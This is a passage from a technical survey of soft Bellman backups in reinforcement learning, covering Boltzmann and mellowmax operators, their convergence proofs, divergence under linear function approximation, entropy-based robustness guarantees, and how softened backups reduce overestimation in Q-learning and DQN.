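The band can be very wide. In Asadi and Littman's problem at β = 16.55, the formula allows values 2.6 below an optimum of 1.1. For an Atari game with 18 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and β = 10, it allows values 140 below the optimum, although the optimum cannot exceed 100.

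Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, use a shorter argument to prove a bound that is tighter in most practical settings. The log-sum-exp equals the Boltzmann average plus τ times the entropy of its weights, and is never below the maximum. The average therefore falls short of the maximum by at most τ times that entropy, and so by at most (log n)/β. The values then end up within (log n)/(β(1 − γ)) of the optimum. In the same Atari example this is about 29, which is still a large loss, but the bound does exclude some outcomes.

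### Does the error shrink exponentially?

Song and colleagues also claim that the Boltzmann operator approaches the ordinary one exponentially fast as β grows, whereas the gap between mellowmax and the ordinary operator shrinks only in proportion to 1/β. They suggest this may be why their experiments did not need very large values of β.

With two actions, the average falls short of the maximum by exactly

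g / (1 + exp(βg))

For a fixed gap g between two action values, the Boltzmann backup's error relative to the maximum shrinks exponentially as β grows. With action values of 1 and 0, the error is below 0.0001 at β = 10, while mellowmax falls short by 0.069. The decay rate is g, so closely matched actions need a much larger β. For a given β, the error is largest, at about 0.28/β, when g is about 1.28/β. This is also the gap at which the backup's derivative with respect to the worse action's value turns negative.

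| β | Shortfall when the gap is 1 | Largest shortfall over all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.028 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.014 |

The proof in Song and colleagues' appendix holds the gaps fixed while β increases. This is reasonable for a single problem with clear differences between its actions, but it cannot give a bound that holds for every problem. Their formula for ζ includes the term 1/(β + 2), which decays no faster than 1/β.

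The slower rate occurs in a simple problem where an agent stays in one state forever and chooses at each step between a reward of zero and a penalty of 1.28 temperatures. The best possible value is zero, but the Boltzmann backup converges to −0.28/(β(1 − γ)) because its average includes the same small loss at every step. With γ = 0.99, the error is about 28 temperatures. This error does not change the ranking of the actions, since both lead back to the same state.

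The two-action limit also gives a much narrower band for Asadi and Littman's problem. At β = 16.55 the largest shortfall is 0.017, so the value of b must end up between about 0.28 and 1.11.

### Mellowmax with a temperature for each state

Replacing the Boltzmann average with mellowmax restores the non-expansion property, so the backup has a unique fixed point. Using mellowmax in SARSA also requires a policy whose expected Q-value equals the mellowmax value.

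Many policies satisfy that condition, and Asadi and Littman choose the most random of them. The answer turns out to be a Boltzmann policy with a different inverse temperature β in each state. Writing M for the mellowmax of the Q-values, β is the solution of

Σ exp(β(Qᵢ − M)) (Qᵢ − M) = 0

The left side increases steadily with β, from negative to positive, so there is only one solution, which a standard root-finding routine can locate. SARSA with this policy is guaranteed to converge to a unique fixed point.

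The adjustment makes the policy more random than a Boltzmann policy at the original temperature. In the hall, mellowmax at τ = 0.5 has a value of 0.717, so the robot must take the left door 71.7% of the time, which corresponds to a Boltzmann temperature of about 1.08. If the doors were worth 10 and 0, an ordinary Boltzmann policy at τ = 0.5 would choose the wrong one about twice in a billion attempts. The mellowmax policy would have a temperature of about 3 and choose the wrong door 3.5% of the time.

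Mellowmax has a single fixed point, but it is also less accurate. It is never above the Boltzmann average at the same temperature, because it subtracts τ log n from the log-sum-exp, while the Boltzmann average subtracts τ times the entropy of the Boltzmann distribution, which is at most τ log n. In the two-state problem, mellowmax gives the starting state a value of about 0.43, which is below every Boltzmann fixed point and below the true optimum of 1.11.

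Asadi and Littman found that the mellowmax policy performed about as well as the Boltzmann policy in practice. They tested SARSA on a task in which a taxi collects up to three passengers, with a reward of 1 for delivering one, 3 for two and 15 for all three. Averaged over 25 runs, both policies earned far more than ε-greedy, which rarely delivered all three passengers. The Boltzmann policy's lack of a convergence guarantee did not visibly hurt its performance.

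The root-finding step must run at every state the agent visits. Song and colleagues judged that this required too much computation for Atari, so they used mellowmax only in the learning target, where no matching policy is needed. They also noted that mellowmax does not fit directly into double Q-learning, which needs explicit action probabilities from one network to weight the values from another.

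### Soft mellowmax

Mellowmax gives every action the same weight before it takes the exponential. With many poor actions this can pull the result well below the maximum, a problem that Gan, Zhang and Tan (2020), in *Stabilizing Q Learning Via Soft Mellowmax Operator*, call oversmoothing. They replace the equal weights with Boltzmann weights:

τ log Σ wᵢ exp(Qᵢ/τ), where wᵢ = exp(κQᵢ) / Σ exp(κQⱼ)

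The number κ is a separate inverse temperature for the weights (Gan and colleagues write α for it, and ω for 1/τ). Setting κ to zero gives mellowmax. The formula matches the value of a state under a penalty for departing from a reference policy, except that the reference policy changes with the Q-values.

That change brings back the original difficulty. Gan and colleagues prove that, for positive κ, their operator is certain to be a contraction if κ is no larger than

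(1/τ) / (exp(c/τ) − 1), where c = 2Rmax/(1 − γ)

Here Rmax is the largest absolute reward. The paper also shows that contraction is not guaranteed beyond this range. With κ = τ = 1, changing one of two action values from 50 to 5 while the other stays at 1 changes the output by 45.018.

The theorem covers only a tiny range of parameter values in most problems. The paper's main experiments use κ = 10 and 1/τ = 5. With γ = 0.99, those settings would meet the condition only if no reward exceeded about 0.0004. The condition is sufficient but may be stricter than necessary. However, a direct calculation for two actions gives an expansion factor of 1.19 at these settings, almost the same as the Boltzmann average's 1.20.

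The final error is still bounded at these settings. When κ is at least 1/τ, the Q-values end up within γτ log((1 + n)/2)/(1 − γ) of the optimum, whether or not they converge. The bound for mellowmax has log n in place of log((1 + n)/2). With 18 actions, the logarithms are 2.25 for the Boltzmann backup and 2.89 for mellowmax, so the Boltzmann bound is about a fifth smaller.

The new operator, soft mellowmax, had the highest average score in all four small video games tested, with each method tuned separately for each game. In Pixelcopter it scored 40.1, against 31.8 for the Boltzmann backup and 28.3 for mellowmax. In Catcher it led the Boltzmann backup by only about one point, which is within the variation between runs.

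Gan and colleagues also tested soft mellowmax in StarCraft battles, where a separate agent controls each unit. Its clearest benefit there was that one setting worked in every scenario. Mellowmax won 98% of battles in one scenario with 1/τ = 5 but only 50% with 1/τ = 200, while in another scenario the same two settings won 8% and 62%. Soft mellowmax won 84% and 67% in these scenarios with its settings unchanged. This is good evidence that soft mellowmax is easier to tune, but it doesn't support the contraction theorem, which does not cover the settings used here.

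### Raising β over time

Pan and colleagues keep the Boltzmann average and let β grow without limit as learning proceeds, a method they call the dynamic Boltzmann softmax. They prove that repeated backups converge to the optimal values for any schedule in which β goes to infinity.

The proof never needs the Boltzmann average to be a non-expansion. Each Boltzmann backup differs from an ordinary backup by at most (log n)/β, and the ordinary backup is a contraction. After t backups the error is therefore at most

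γᵗ × (initial error) + log n × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ/βₖ

where the sum runs over the backups k = 1, …, t. Discounting shrinks the early terms, where β was small, and the recent terms are small because β is now large. Individual backups may still enlarge differences along the way without affecting the limit. Pan and colleagues prove that Q-learning from sampled experience also converges with such a schedule.

If βₖ = kᵖ, a larger p makes planning in a known problem converge faster. But when the agent has to learn from experience, a schedule that rises too quickly turns the average into a maximum while the estimates are still poor. Pan and colleagues tested this in a 10-by-10 grid maze where the agent earned a reward only for reaching the goal. A quadratic schedule worked best, a linear one did worse than ordinary Q-learning, and steeper ones behaved much like ordinary Q-learning.

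For deep networks they used β = ct² and adjusted c during training. After each update, the program measured how well the new network predicted the next piece of experience and moved c in the direction that would have reduced the error. This agent beat DQN in 40 of 49 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%, its median score was 104%, compared with 85% for DQN. With a fixed c tuned for each game, the median was almost the same, but the agent beat DQN in only 33 games.

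These comparisons are with DQN's hard maximum, so they do not show that raising β works better than keeping it constant. Song and colleagues tested this on Atari with a slower, logarithmic schedule and found no improvement over a constant temperature. The convergence theorem also depends on the backup approaching a hard maximum as β rises, so any lasting advantage has to come from what the agent learned while β was still low.

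## What is proved about learning from samples and about robustness

The contraction argument for soft backups applies to exact updates in a table. Several theorems extend parts of it to learning from observed transitions, each under assumptions about where the data come from and how the agent stores its Q-values.

### Finite tables

Littman and Szepesvári's theorem implies that tabular log-sum-exp Q-learning converges, but it doesn't bound the number of samples needed. Jeong and Lee bound the error after k updates for both the log-sum-exp and the Boltzmann backup. They assume a constant learning rate α, any fixed positive temperature, rewards between −1 and 1, and independent samples from a fixed distribution that gives every state-action pair a positive probability.

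Their proof bounds the estimates between two simpler processes. The lower process replaces the log-sum-exp with the value of the truly optimal action, and the upper process replaces it with its upper bound, the maximum plus τ log n. Both processes receive the same sampling noise, so subtracting one from the other cancels it.

With the log-sum-exp, the initial error shrinks by a factor of roughly 1 − α(1 − γ)d per update, where d is the probability of the least-sampled state-action pair. Two errors remain however long learning lasts. One comes from sampling noise and is proportional to √α at a given temperature. The other comes from the temperature and is at most τ log n / (d(1 − γ)). It remains because the bound is on the distance to the ordinary Q*, while the algorithm approaches the soft values.

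The bound is very loose. The paper's test problem has two states, two actions and γ = 0.9, so no Q-value can exceed 10. If all four state-action pairs are equally likely, the noise term alone is about 588 at α = 0.001 and β = 1,000. Reducing that term to 1 requires a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the initial error then takes about 14 billion updates to shrink by a factor of e.

The Boltzmann version has the same form and guarantees closeness but not convergence. In the experiment, the log-sum-exp error fell as β grew, but the Boltzmann error did not. Jeong and Lee attribute this to a fixed point that can move with β. This movement cannot be the main reason at large β, because with two actions and γ = 0.9, exact Boltzmann backups end up within about 2.5/β of Q*, or 0.025 at β = 100. Any larger error must come from sampling noise or unfinished learning. The experiment also chose actions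 with a Boltzmann policy on the current estimates, so its data distribution shifted during learning, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed distribution.

Neither bound limits regret, the reward an agent loses while collecting data. The theorems assume that the data come from a distribution that covers every state-action pair.

### Lower temperatures and the policy they lead to

A lower temperature brings the soft Q-values closer to Q*, but the policy can still favor one of two equally good options. Suppose option B in the earlier example earned 1, the same as A. The ten worthless actions in B's last state would still add τ log 10 to its soft value. The Boltzmann policy divides this by τ, so it would pick B ten times as often as A at every temperature.

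In a finite table, the soft-optimal policy still converges as τ falls to zero, and in the example its odds converge to ten to one. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show that the policy may not converge in continuous spaces, because an error in the values that shrinks in proportion to τ has a constant effect on the policy. They address this by computing the Q-values at a much lower temperature than the policy uses. With values at temperature τ² and a policy at temperature τ, the odds in the example are 1.26 to one at τ = 0.1 and approach even as τ falls. Under suitable conditions, the policy converges to the reference policy restricted to the optimal actions.

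The soft Q-values themselves converge even in continuous spaces, though not always to Q*. For example, suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and is rewarded only for picking exactly ½. A uniform reference policy has zero probability of picking ½, so the soft value is 0 at every temperature. These results are for exact values and do not account for sampling error.

### How function approximation breaks the contraction

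The simplest alternative to a table is a linear function, which computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of a few features of the state and action. The new values after a backup usually do not fit this form, so the program projects them by picking the weights that minimize the average squared distance to them over the data. The Bellman operator shrinks the largest error, but the projection can increase it again. The combination may not shrink the squared distance either, because the Bellman operator can increase that distance even though projection never does.

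Suppose the robot can only walk from the corridor to the hall and then wait there forever, with no rewards, so that both true values are zero. A single weight θ sets the value of the corridor to θ and that of the hall to 2θ. With γ = 0.9, the target in both places is 1.8θ. If half the data come from each place, the new weight θ′ minimises

(θ′ − 1.8θ)² + (2θ′ − 1.8θ)²

The solution is θ′ = 1.08θ, so the weight grows by 8% each round and is 47 times its starting value after fifty rounds. Linear Q-learning, which makes a small correction after each sample, also diverges on average.

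Each place has only one action, so the maximum, the log-sum-exp, mellowmax and the Boltzmann average are identical, and no soft backup or temperature can prevent this divergence. Different data can prevent it, because the weight shrinks to zero when less than a third of the samples come from the corridor. A robot moving through this building would spend almost all its time in the hall, so its own samples would meet this condition.

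A solution to the projected Bellman equation is a set of weights that stays the same after a backup followed by projection. The equation may have no solution or several. Lim and Lee (2025), in *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation*, give examples where repeated fitting converges and linear Q-learning does not, and examples of the reverse. They also show that linear Q-learning can converge to a solution whose policy is suboptimal.

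A common remedy is a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. In the corridor example, linear Q-learning adds 0.2θ to the weight on average per unit of learning rate, so a pull of more than 0.2θ stops the growth. But a penalty that stabilises one method may be too weak for another. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives an example where penalised repeated fitting converges while penalised linear Q-learning diverges from every nonzero start.

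Another remedy is to cap the values. *Regularized Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) passes the soft state value V through δ tanh(V/δ), which keeps it between −δ and δ. This prevents divergence, but the result can still be wrong. With δ = 10 and a positive starting weight, repeated fitting in the corridor example settles at values of about 2.5 and 4.9, when the correct values are zero.

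A soft policy can also help when it is used only to collect data. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in $L^2$*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) leave the original update and its hard maximum unchanged, but collect data with a Boltzmann-like policy that includes some uniform randomness and adapts its temperature during learning. They prove that the weights approach a bounded set at a known rate. The weights therefore don't diverge to infinity, but they need not converge to a single answer or come close to the optimum.

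### Soft Q-learning with linear features

*On Gaussian approximation for entropy-regularized Q-learning with function approximation* (Rubtsov, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that Q-learning with the log-sum-exp backup converges under certain conditions. The agent learns from one long trajectory under a fixed behavior policy, and the influence of the starting point must fade quickly. The temperature is fixed and the learning rate falls as t^(−ω), with ω between ½ and 1. The typical error in the weights then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−ω/2), with constants that depend on the problem.

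They also prove that the distribution of the error in the averaged weights approaches a bell curve, which is a step towards confidence intervals for learned values. With ω = ¾, the gap between that distribution and the bell curve shrinks as n^(−1/4) after n samples, up to logarithmic factors, so making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as much data. Softness helps because the log-sum-exp is smooth, whereas the maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie. Comparable results for ordinary Q-learning need an extra assumption, such as a unique optimal policy. The advantage shrinks at low temperatures because the bound on the error of a linear approximation to the update grows as 1/τ.

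The theorem assumes that, for every setting of the weights, the features' covariance matrix under the behavior policy exceeds γ² times their covariance matrix under the Boltzmann policy. This is a strong condition, but Rubtsov and colleagues warn that the algorithm may diverge without one like it.

The condition is restrictive even for an ordinary table, which has one feature per state-action pair. With large enough weights, the Boltzmann policy can pick any given action almost every time, so the behavior policy must pick every action with a probability above γ². Because the probabilities of the n actions add up to one, γ must be below 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two actions and 0.24 for 18. Raising the temperature does not relax the condition, because larger weights cancel the effect. Tabular learning converges even when the condition fails, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary.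 It is easier to meet when different actions share features.

The theorem guarantees convergence to the solution of the projected soft equation and gives a rate. It does not bound that solution's distance from Q*.

### An infinitely wide neural network

In a neural network, the features change during learning. In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) analyse a network with one hidden layer in the mean-field limit, where the number of neurons is infinite and a probability distribution describes their weights. Learning runs in continuous time and follows the average update over a fixed data distribution. A penalty pulls the weights towards zero, and random noise constantly disturbs them.

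In Q-learning, the learning targets move with the weights. If the targets were frozen, the noise and the penalty would drive the weights towards a best fit at some rate. Settai and colleagues prove that soft Q-learning converges exponentially fast to a single weight distribution if this rate exceeds the sensitivity of the best fit to changes in the targets.

The noise acts like a bonus for the entropy of the weights, not of the policy. For soft Q-learning, the paper bounds the sensitivity by γ times the square of the steepest slope of a neuron's output with respect to its weights. The policy's temperature does not appear in this bound.

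A second theorem bounds the distance from the limit to the exact soft Q-values. It requires finitely many states and actions, and every state-action pair must have positive probability in the data. The bound multiplies the network's fitting error and a regularisation error by 1/((1 − γ)√d), where d is again the probability of the rarest pair. With a million equally likely pairs and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 100,000.

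The paper's experiments estimated the values of fixed policies in small versions of the games Asterix and Breakout, and did not use soft Q-learning. In Asterix, the error fell and then rose again without regularisation, and the weight penalty largely prevented the rise. In Breakout, learning was already stable. Adding noise made little further difference. These runs do not test the convergence condition. They used a penalty coefficient of 0.1, while one sufficient version of the condition requires a coefficient above 9,900 for the network used.

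### Robustness to changed rewards

An entropy bonus also gives a guarantee about how a trained policy performs when its task changes. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, consider an adversary that sees the policy and changes the rewards or the dynamics, within limits, to reduce the policy's return as much as possible.

For a single decision, let the adversary replace each reward rᵢ with a new reward r̃ᵢ, provided that

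τ log Σ exp((rᵢ − r̃ᵢ)/τ) ≤ ε

No action can lose more than ε, and lowering one reward leaves less room to lower the others. The worst expected reward for a policy π is then

Σ πᵢrᵢ + τH(π) − ε

Since ε is a constant, the policy with the best worst case is the one that maximises reward plus entropy.

In the hall with doors worth 1 and 0, let τ = 0.5 and ε = 0.347. If the robot always goes left, the adversary can cut its reward to about 0.653. If the robot follows the Boltzmann policy, the adversary's best move is to make both doors worth 0.717, so the robot earns 0.717. Without an adversary, the Boltzmann policy earns 0.881 on average, while always going left earns 1. Eysenbach and Levine prove the result for whole episodes, with a temperature of 1 and a limit on the average size of the adversary's changes to the reward.

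The result covers a particular family of reward changes, which may not be the ones a designer cares about. An appendix to *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any family of rewards, some training reward makes the entropy-regularised policy the most robust. The proof sets that reward to the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

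### Robustness to changed dynamics

The theorem for changed dynamics requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward. For an episode of T steps, it is

(1/T) log r + the entropy of the next state

The logarithm penalizes low rewards heavily, and the entropy term raises the reward in places where outcomes are already random. The soft objective with this reward gives a lower bound on the worst-case return under the original reward r. Training on r itself does not give this guarantee. The original rewards must be positive at every step, so the guarantee does not cover a game whose reward is usually zero unless the designer changes its rewards. The entropy term is hard to compute without a model of the environment, but it can be dropped if every state is equally random.

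The size of a change in the dynamics depends on how much less likely it makes each transition. The limit on the average size is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a more random policy is protected against larger changes. A transition that becomes impossible counts as an infinite change, so the theorem does not cover a new wall across a path the robot uses.

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments went beyond the theorem in this respect. When they added an obstacle to a simulated pushing task, a policy trained with an entropy bonus often went around it, while a policy trained without one almost always hit it. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Both policies almost always succeeded when the shift was small, only the entropy-trained policy still worked at 1.5 and 2 cm, and both failed beyond that. In another test, they moved the object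 midway through an episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy bonus coped with larger disturbances.

This worst-case guarantee does not cover learning in an unknown environment. The theorem compares policies by their soft objective in a training environment with given rewards and dynamics, and all permitted changes are measured from that environment. An agent that has not yet found the left door does not know those rewards and dynamics, and the theorem does not bound how long the agent takes to find the door or how much reward it loses before then.

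### Keeping safe actions available

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies whether a policy stays safe under disturbances, rather than whether it keeps earning a high return. A state-action pair is viable if the agent can avoid failure forever afterwards. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, and deterministic dynamics.

A safe policy can assign probability only to viable actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. In a grid with four moves, this limit is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in the open and log 3 ≈ 1.10 beside a cliff. An entropy bonus therefore encourages the agent to stay away from the edge. In the paper's cliff example, higher temperatures moved the most likely path further from the cliff and made it longer.

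Standard algorithms can approximate this constrained problem by penalising failure. Massiani and colleagues prove that large enough penalties bring the solution as close as desired to the constrained one. No finite penalty makes the two identical, because a Boltzmann policy always gives unsafe actions some probability. But above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each viable state is the same as in the constrained problem, so an agent that always takes the most likely action stays safe if there are no disturbances. The evidence that such policies withstand stronger action noise than was present in training comes from experiments.

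### What a deep Q-network does instead

In *Refined Analysis of Entropy-Regularized Actor-Critic*, Labbi, Mangold and colleagues (2026) describe widely used deep methods with an entropy bonus as "poorly understood in theory despite their impressive practical performance". They mean methods that train a separate policy network, but the convergence theorems leave a similar gap for DQN.

DQN learns from a replay memory filled by a changing policy, so its data distribution is not fixed. An agent that learns from screen images sees only a tiny fraction of the possible screens, so its data lack full coverage. DQN's network has several layers and finitely many neurons, and the standard algorithm adds neither noise nor a penalty to the weights. Its usual γ of 0.99 is also far above the limits that the condition for linear features gives in the tabular case.

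DQN's target network keeps the targets fixed between updates, which makes DQN more like repeated fitting than like linear Q-learning, but the corridor example also diverges under repeated fitting. Replacing DQN's maximum with a log-sum-exp makes the targets smooth, but it does not provide the missing coverage or restore the contraction that projection can destroy.

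## Estimation errors and why a soft backup can help

Errors in the Q-values help explain why a soft backup can outperform the maximum in a neural network, which the convergence theorems do not account for. When the Q-values are exact, their maximum is the right value to back up. A learning agent has only estimates, and the maximum favours those that are too high.

### How a maximum turns noise into overestimation

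Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is correct on average, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem for Q-learning in 1993. They showed that it arises even when rewards and transitions are not random, because approximating the Q-values introduces errors.

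Backups then carry the error into later estimates. Suppose the ten actions give no reward and lead back to the same state, γ is 0.9, and every round of backups adds fresh errors of the same size. The estimates average 0 after the first round. The next targets use the maximum estimate, so the average rises to 0.9 × 1.54 ≈ 1.39, then to 2.63, and eventually settles near 13.8. With γ = 0.99, it settles near 152. When Q-values are stored in a table, a falling learning rate averages out the noise and the overestimate eventually disappears, but a neural network can keep making new fitting errors throughout training.

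Overestimation can change which action looks best only if it is uneven. Suppose the robot can take a reward of 1 and finish, or enter a room with ten buttons that each end the task with no reward. If the errors in the buttons' estimated values are independent and standard normal, and γ is 0.9, entering the room looks worth about 1.4 on average, so the robot will tend to prefer it.

Fox and colleagues point out that within a single state, noise does the most harm when the true difference in value between two actions is about the size of the errors. If the difference is much larger, the agent rarely confuses the actions, and if it is much smaller, confusing them does little harm. Once errors spread between states, though, even a clearly bad action can look best because it leads to states with inflated values. An agent that mostly follows its own estimates will partly correct this, because it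 will visit the overvalued states and collect the data that brings their values down.

### The soft backups on the same example

For the same ten noisy estimates and τ = 1, mellowmax takes the logarithm of the average of exp(error). The expected value of exp(error) is e^½ for a standard normal error, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so mellowmax averages at most 0.5. With these errors, the Boltzmann backup averages 1 minus the expected sum of its squared weights. That sum is at least 1/10, so the average is at most 0.9. The log-sum-exp is always log 10 ≈ 2.30 above mellowmax.

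| Summary of the ten estimates | Average output at τ = 1 (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.54 |
| Mellowmax | between 0 and 0.50 |
| Boltzmann average | between 0 and 0.90 |
| Log-sum-exp | between 2.30 and 2.80 |

The overestimation argument therefore supports mellowmax and the Boltzmann average, but not the plain log-sum-exp, which is at least as large as the maximum at every temperature.

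Most of the log-sum-exp's excess is the entropy bonus, which the designer added on purpose and which is at most τ log n in each state. With ten equally good actions, the correct soft value is 2.30, so noise accounts for at most 0.5 of the output, the same as for mellowmax. The bonus is not an error if the designer wants the agent to maximise reward plus entropy. If the aim is ordinary reward, however, the bonus can lead the robot into the room of worthless buttons, just as noise can.

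Mellowmax and the Boltzmann average help only if the temperature is high enough compared with the errors, because both are at most τ log n below the maximum. At τ = 0.1 this bound is 0.23, so both still average at least 1.31 in this example.

But a high temperature also blurs real differences between actions. If one of the ten actions is worth 1 and the others 0, then at τ = 1 mellowmax gives 0.16 and the Boltzmann average gives 0.23, even with perfect estimates. Adding standard normal errors to the estimates raises the average mellowmax value to at most 0.66, so the agent now underestimates the true maximum of 1 on average.

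### G-learning

Fox and colleagues designed G-learning to start soft and harden as the estimates improve. In terms of rewards, its update is

G(s, a) ← (1 − α) G(s, a) + α [ r + γτ log Σ π̄(b|s′) exp(G(s′, b)/τ) ]

where π̄ is the fixed reference policy. With a uniform π̄, as in all their experiments, this is the mellowmax backup.

Fox and colleagues' argument for changing the temperature assumes estimates that are correct on average. At a very high temperature, the target averages over the actions of the reference policy, which usually gives too low a value. At zero temperature, the target uses the maximum, which gives too high a value. The target changes continuously in between, so some temperature must give no bias. The proof does not identify this temperature, which can differ from state to state and from update to update. Fox and colleagues imagine an oracle that supplies it. In practice,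 they set β = 1/τ to kt, where t is the number of updates, and choose k from a few preliminary runs. They also tried tying β to the size of recent prediction errors, with similar results.

Their main test was an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a goal. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and 80% of the time it then slid at random into a neighbouring square. Each step cost 1 in the simplest version. In another, the cost was random with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. In the noisiest, every state-action pair had its own average cost between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 4. The program picked states and actions uniformly at random, so the test compared update rules rather than exploration methods.

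Over 250,000 updates and 100 runs, G-learning beat Q-learning, double Q-learning and three other methods on bias, absolute error and the quality of the resulting policy in both versions with noisy costs. The noisier versions needed slower temperature schedules. With k = 10⁻⁴, the value for the middle version, the temperature had fallen to 0.04 by the end. G-learning had an advantage because Fox and colleagues tuned k separately for each version, while ordinary Q-learning has no such parameter.

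One competing method averaged over the uniform policy instead of taking a maximum. It converges to the wrong values, yet early in learning it always did better than Q-learning. Q-learning based its early updates on very little data and had to undo them later, while the averaging method was already learning roughly which parts of the grid were close to the goal.

Fox and colleagues also tested a walk along a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −5 for a fall. The agent chose a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest path, which ran along the edge, so its random actions sometimes made it fall. G-learning stayed further from the edge, even further than an on-policy method that accounts for random actions directly. As in Massiani and colleagues' cliff example, the penalty favours places where the agent has no move to rule out. The temperature fell very slowly and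 was still 4 after 250,000 updates, so the penalty stayed large throughout.

### A temperature that removes the bias

For two actions there is a formula for the unbiased temperature, although it applies to the Boltzmann average and not to G-learning's own backup. Fox (2019), in *Toward Provably Unbiased Temporal-Difference Value Estimation*, assumes that the estimated gap between the actions is normally distributed around the true gap μ with variance σ². The Boltzmann average is then correct on average when

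β = 2|μ|/σ²

The Boltzmann average equals the better action's estimate minus a correction, which is the estimated gap x times the weight on the worse action. The correction lowers the average when x is positive and raises it when noise has reversed the ranking, making x negative. For any x > 0, an estimated gap of +x is exp(2μx/σ²) times as likely as one of −x, but the weight on the worse action is exp(βx) times as large at −x as at +x. When these two factors are equal, the corrections cancel on average.

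If the doors are worth 1 and 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the estimated gap has variance 2 and the formula gives β = 1. After averaging 100 such observations per door, the variance is 0.02 and β should be 100. This supports the linear schedule in G-learning, since the variance of an average usually falls in proportion to the amount of data. If the doors are equally good, β should be zero no matter how much data the robot has.

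The formula needs the true gap, which the agent is still trying to learn. Fox estimated it from the spread of 20 separate value tables and turned each choice among eight directions into three binary choices. In a small grid world, the resulting schedule seemed to converge faster than schedules with twice or half the β, and faster than a hard maximum. The tables started from the optimal values plus noise. No real agent would have those values, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't test a usable algorithm.

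### Overestimation in deep Q-networks

Song and colleagues looked for the same effect in DQN with the Boltzmann backup. Their overestimation theorem takes two assumptions from van Hasselt and colleagues' analysis of double Q-learning:

- All actions in a state have the same true value.
- Each estimate equals that value plus an error.

Under these assumptions, the Boltzmann backup overestimates no more than the maximum does, because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value. Its overestimation increases with β. The theorem also gives an upper bound on how much the Boltzmann backup can reduce the overestimation, but the bound is loose. For ten actions at β = 1, the bound is at least 3, about twice the total overestimation in the standard normal example.

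Under the assumption of equal action values, if the errors are independent and average zero, the expected Boltzmann average cannot fall below the true value, so any reduction is an improvement. Once the actions differ in value, the reduction can push the estimate too low. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the backup can overcompensate, and found the effect much smaller when the backup was combined with double Q-learning.

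In simulations with standard normal errors, the Boltzmann backup overestimated less than the maximum, both alone and combined with double Q-learning. Mellowmax reduced the error further at the same inverse temperature.

Song and colleagues then measured Q-values during training on six Atari games. The networks with a Boltzmann backup gave lower Q-values than DQN, and the values rose with β. This agrees with the theorem, but it is weak evidence of greater accuracy, because the Boltzmann backup lowers the values whether or not they were too high. Researchers would need to compare the Q-values with the returns the agents earned to tell a corrected overestimate from a new underestimate.

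The gradients are more persuasive evidence. DQN's gradient is the difference between the estimate and its target, multiplied by the slope of the network's output, so inflated values can make the updates large and erratic. Song and colleagues measured the gradient's size in the network's last layer, averaged over 50 inputs. It was smaller and varied less with the Boltzmann backup, and generally became more variable as β rose. The hard maximum clearly harmed DQN in the game Asterix, where its values grew until its gradient exploded, while the softened networks and double DQN kept reasonable values.

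In Asterix, making the backup too soft also hurt performance. At β = 1, the softest setting, the version with double Q-learning had very low Q-values and scored worse than with a hard maximum. Its best score came at β = 5. The useful range of temperatures can therefore be narrow, and it can't be determined in advance from the theorem or the simulations.

### Averaging errors over time

Softening the maximum reduces the effect of errors within one backup. Another approach uses the fact that errors from different backups may cancel. The agent pays a penalty for moving away from its own previous policy, so the reference policy is no longer fixed. After round k it chooses the policy π that maximises

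Σ πᵢQₖ,ᵢ − τD(π‖πₖ)

As with a fixed reference policy, each action's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(Qₖ/τ). Starting from a uniform policy, the probabilities after many rounds are proportional to

exp((Q₀ + Q₁ + … + Qₖ)/τ)

The agent therefore acts on the sum of all its past Q-values, not just the latest ones. If ten equally good actions get fresh standard normal errors in every round, the largest average error over 100 rounds is about 0.15, compared with 1.54 for a single round.

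Vieillard, Scherrer and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, turned this into a bound on lost reward. Let εⱼ be the table of errors made in round j, and let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute entry of a table. With the penalty, after k rounds the value of the agent's policy is below the optimum by at most

2/(1 − γ) × ‖(ε₁ + … + εₖ)/k‖ + 4v/((1 − γ)k)

where v = (Rmax + τ log n)/(1 − γ) and Rmax is the largest absolute reward. The proof assumes that the estimates stay within the range of possible returns, which clipping can ensure. For ordinary backups, the corresponding bound is

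2γ/(1 − γ) × Σ γᵏ⁻ʲ‖εⱼ‖ + 2γᵏRmax/(1 − γ)²

The ordinary bound adds the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors can't cancel. With the penalty, the bound adds the errors before taking the size of the total, so they can. If the errors are independent and average zero, their average shrinks towards zero and the policy converges to the optimal one, while ordinary backups may never converge.

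The penalty also improves the bound's dependence on γ. With γ = 0.99 and errors of size 1 in every round, the error term approaches 19,800 in the ordinary bound but is at most 200 with the penalty, even if all the errors have the same sign and so don't cancel.

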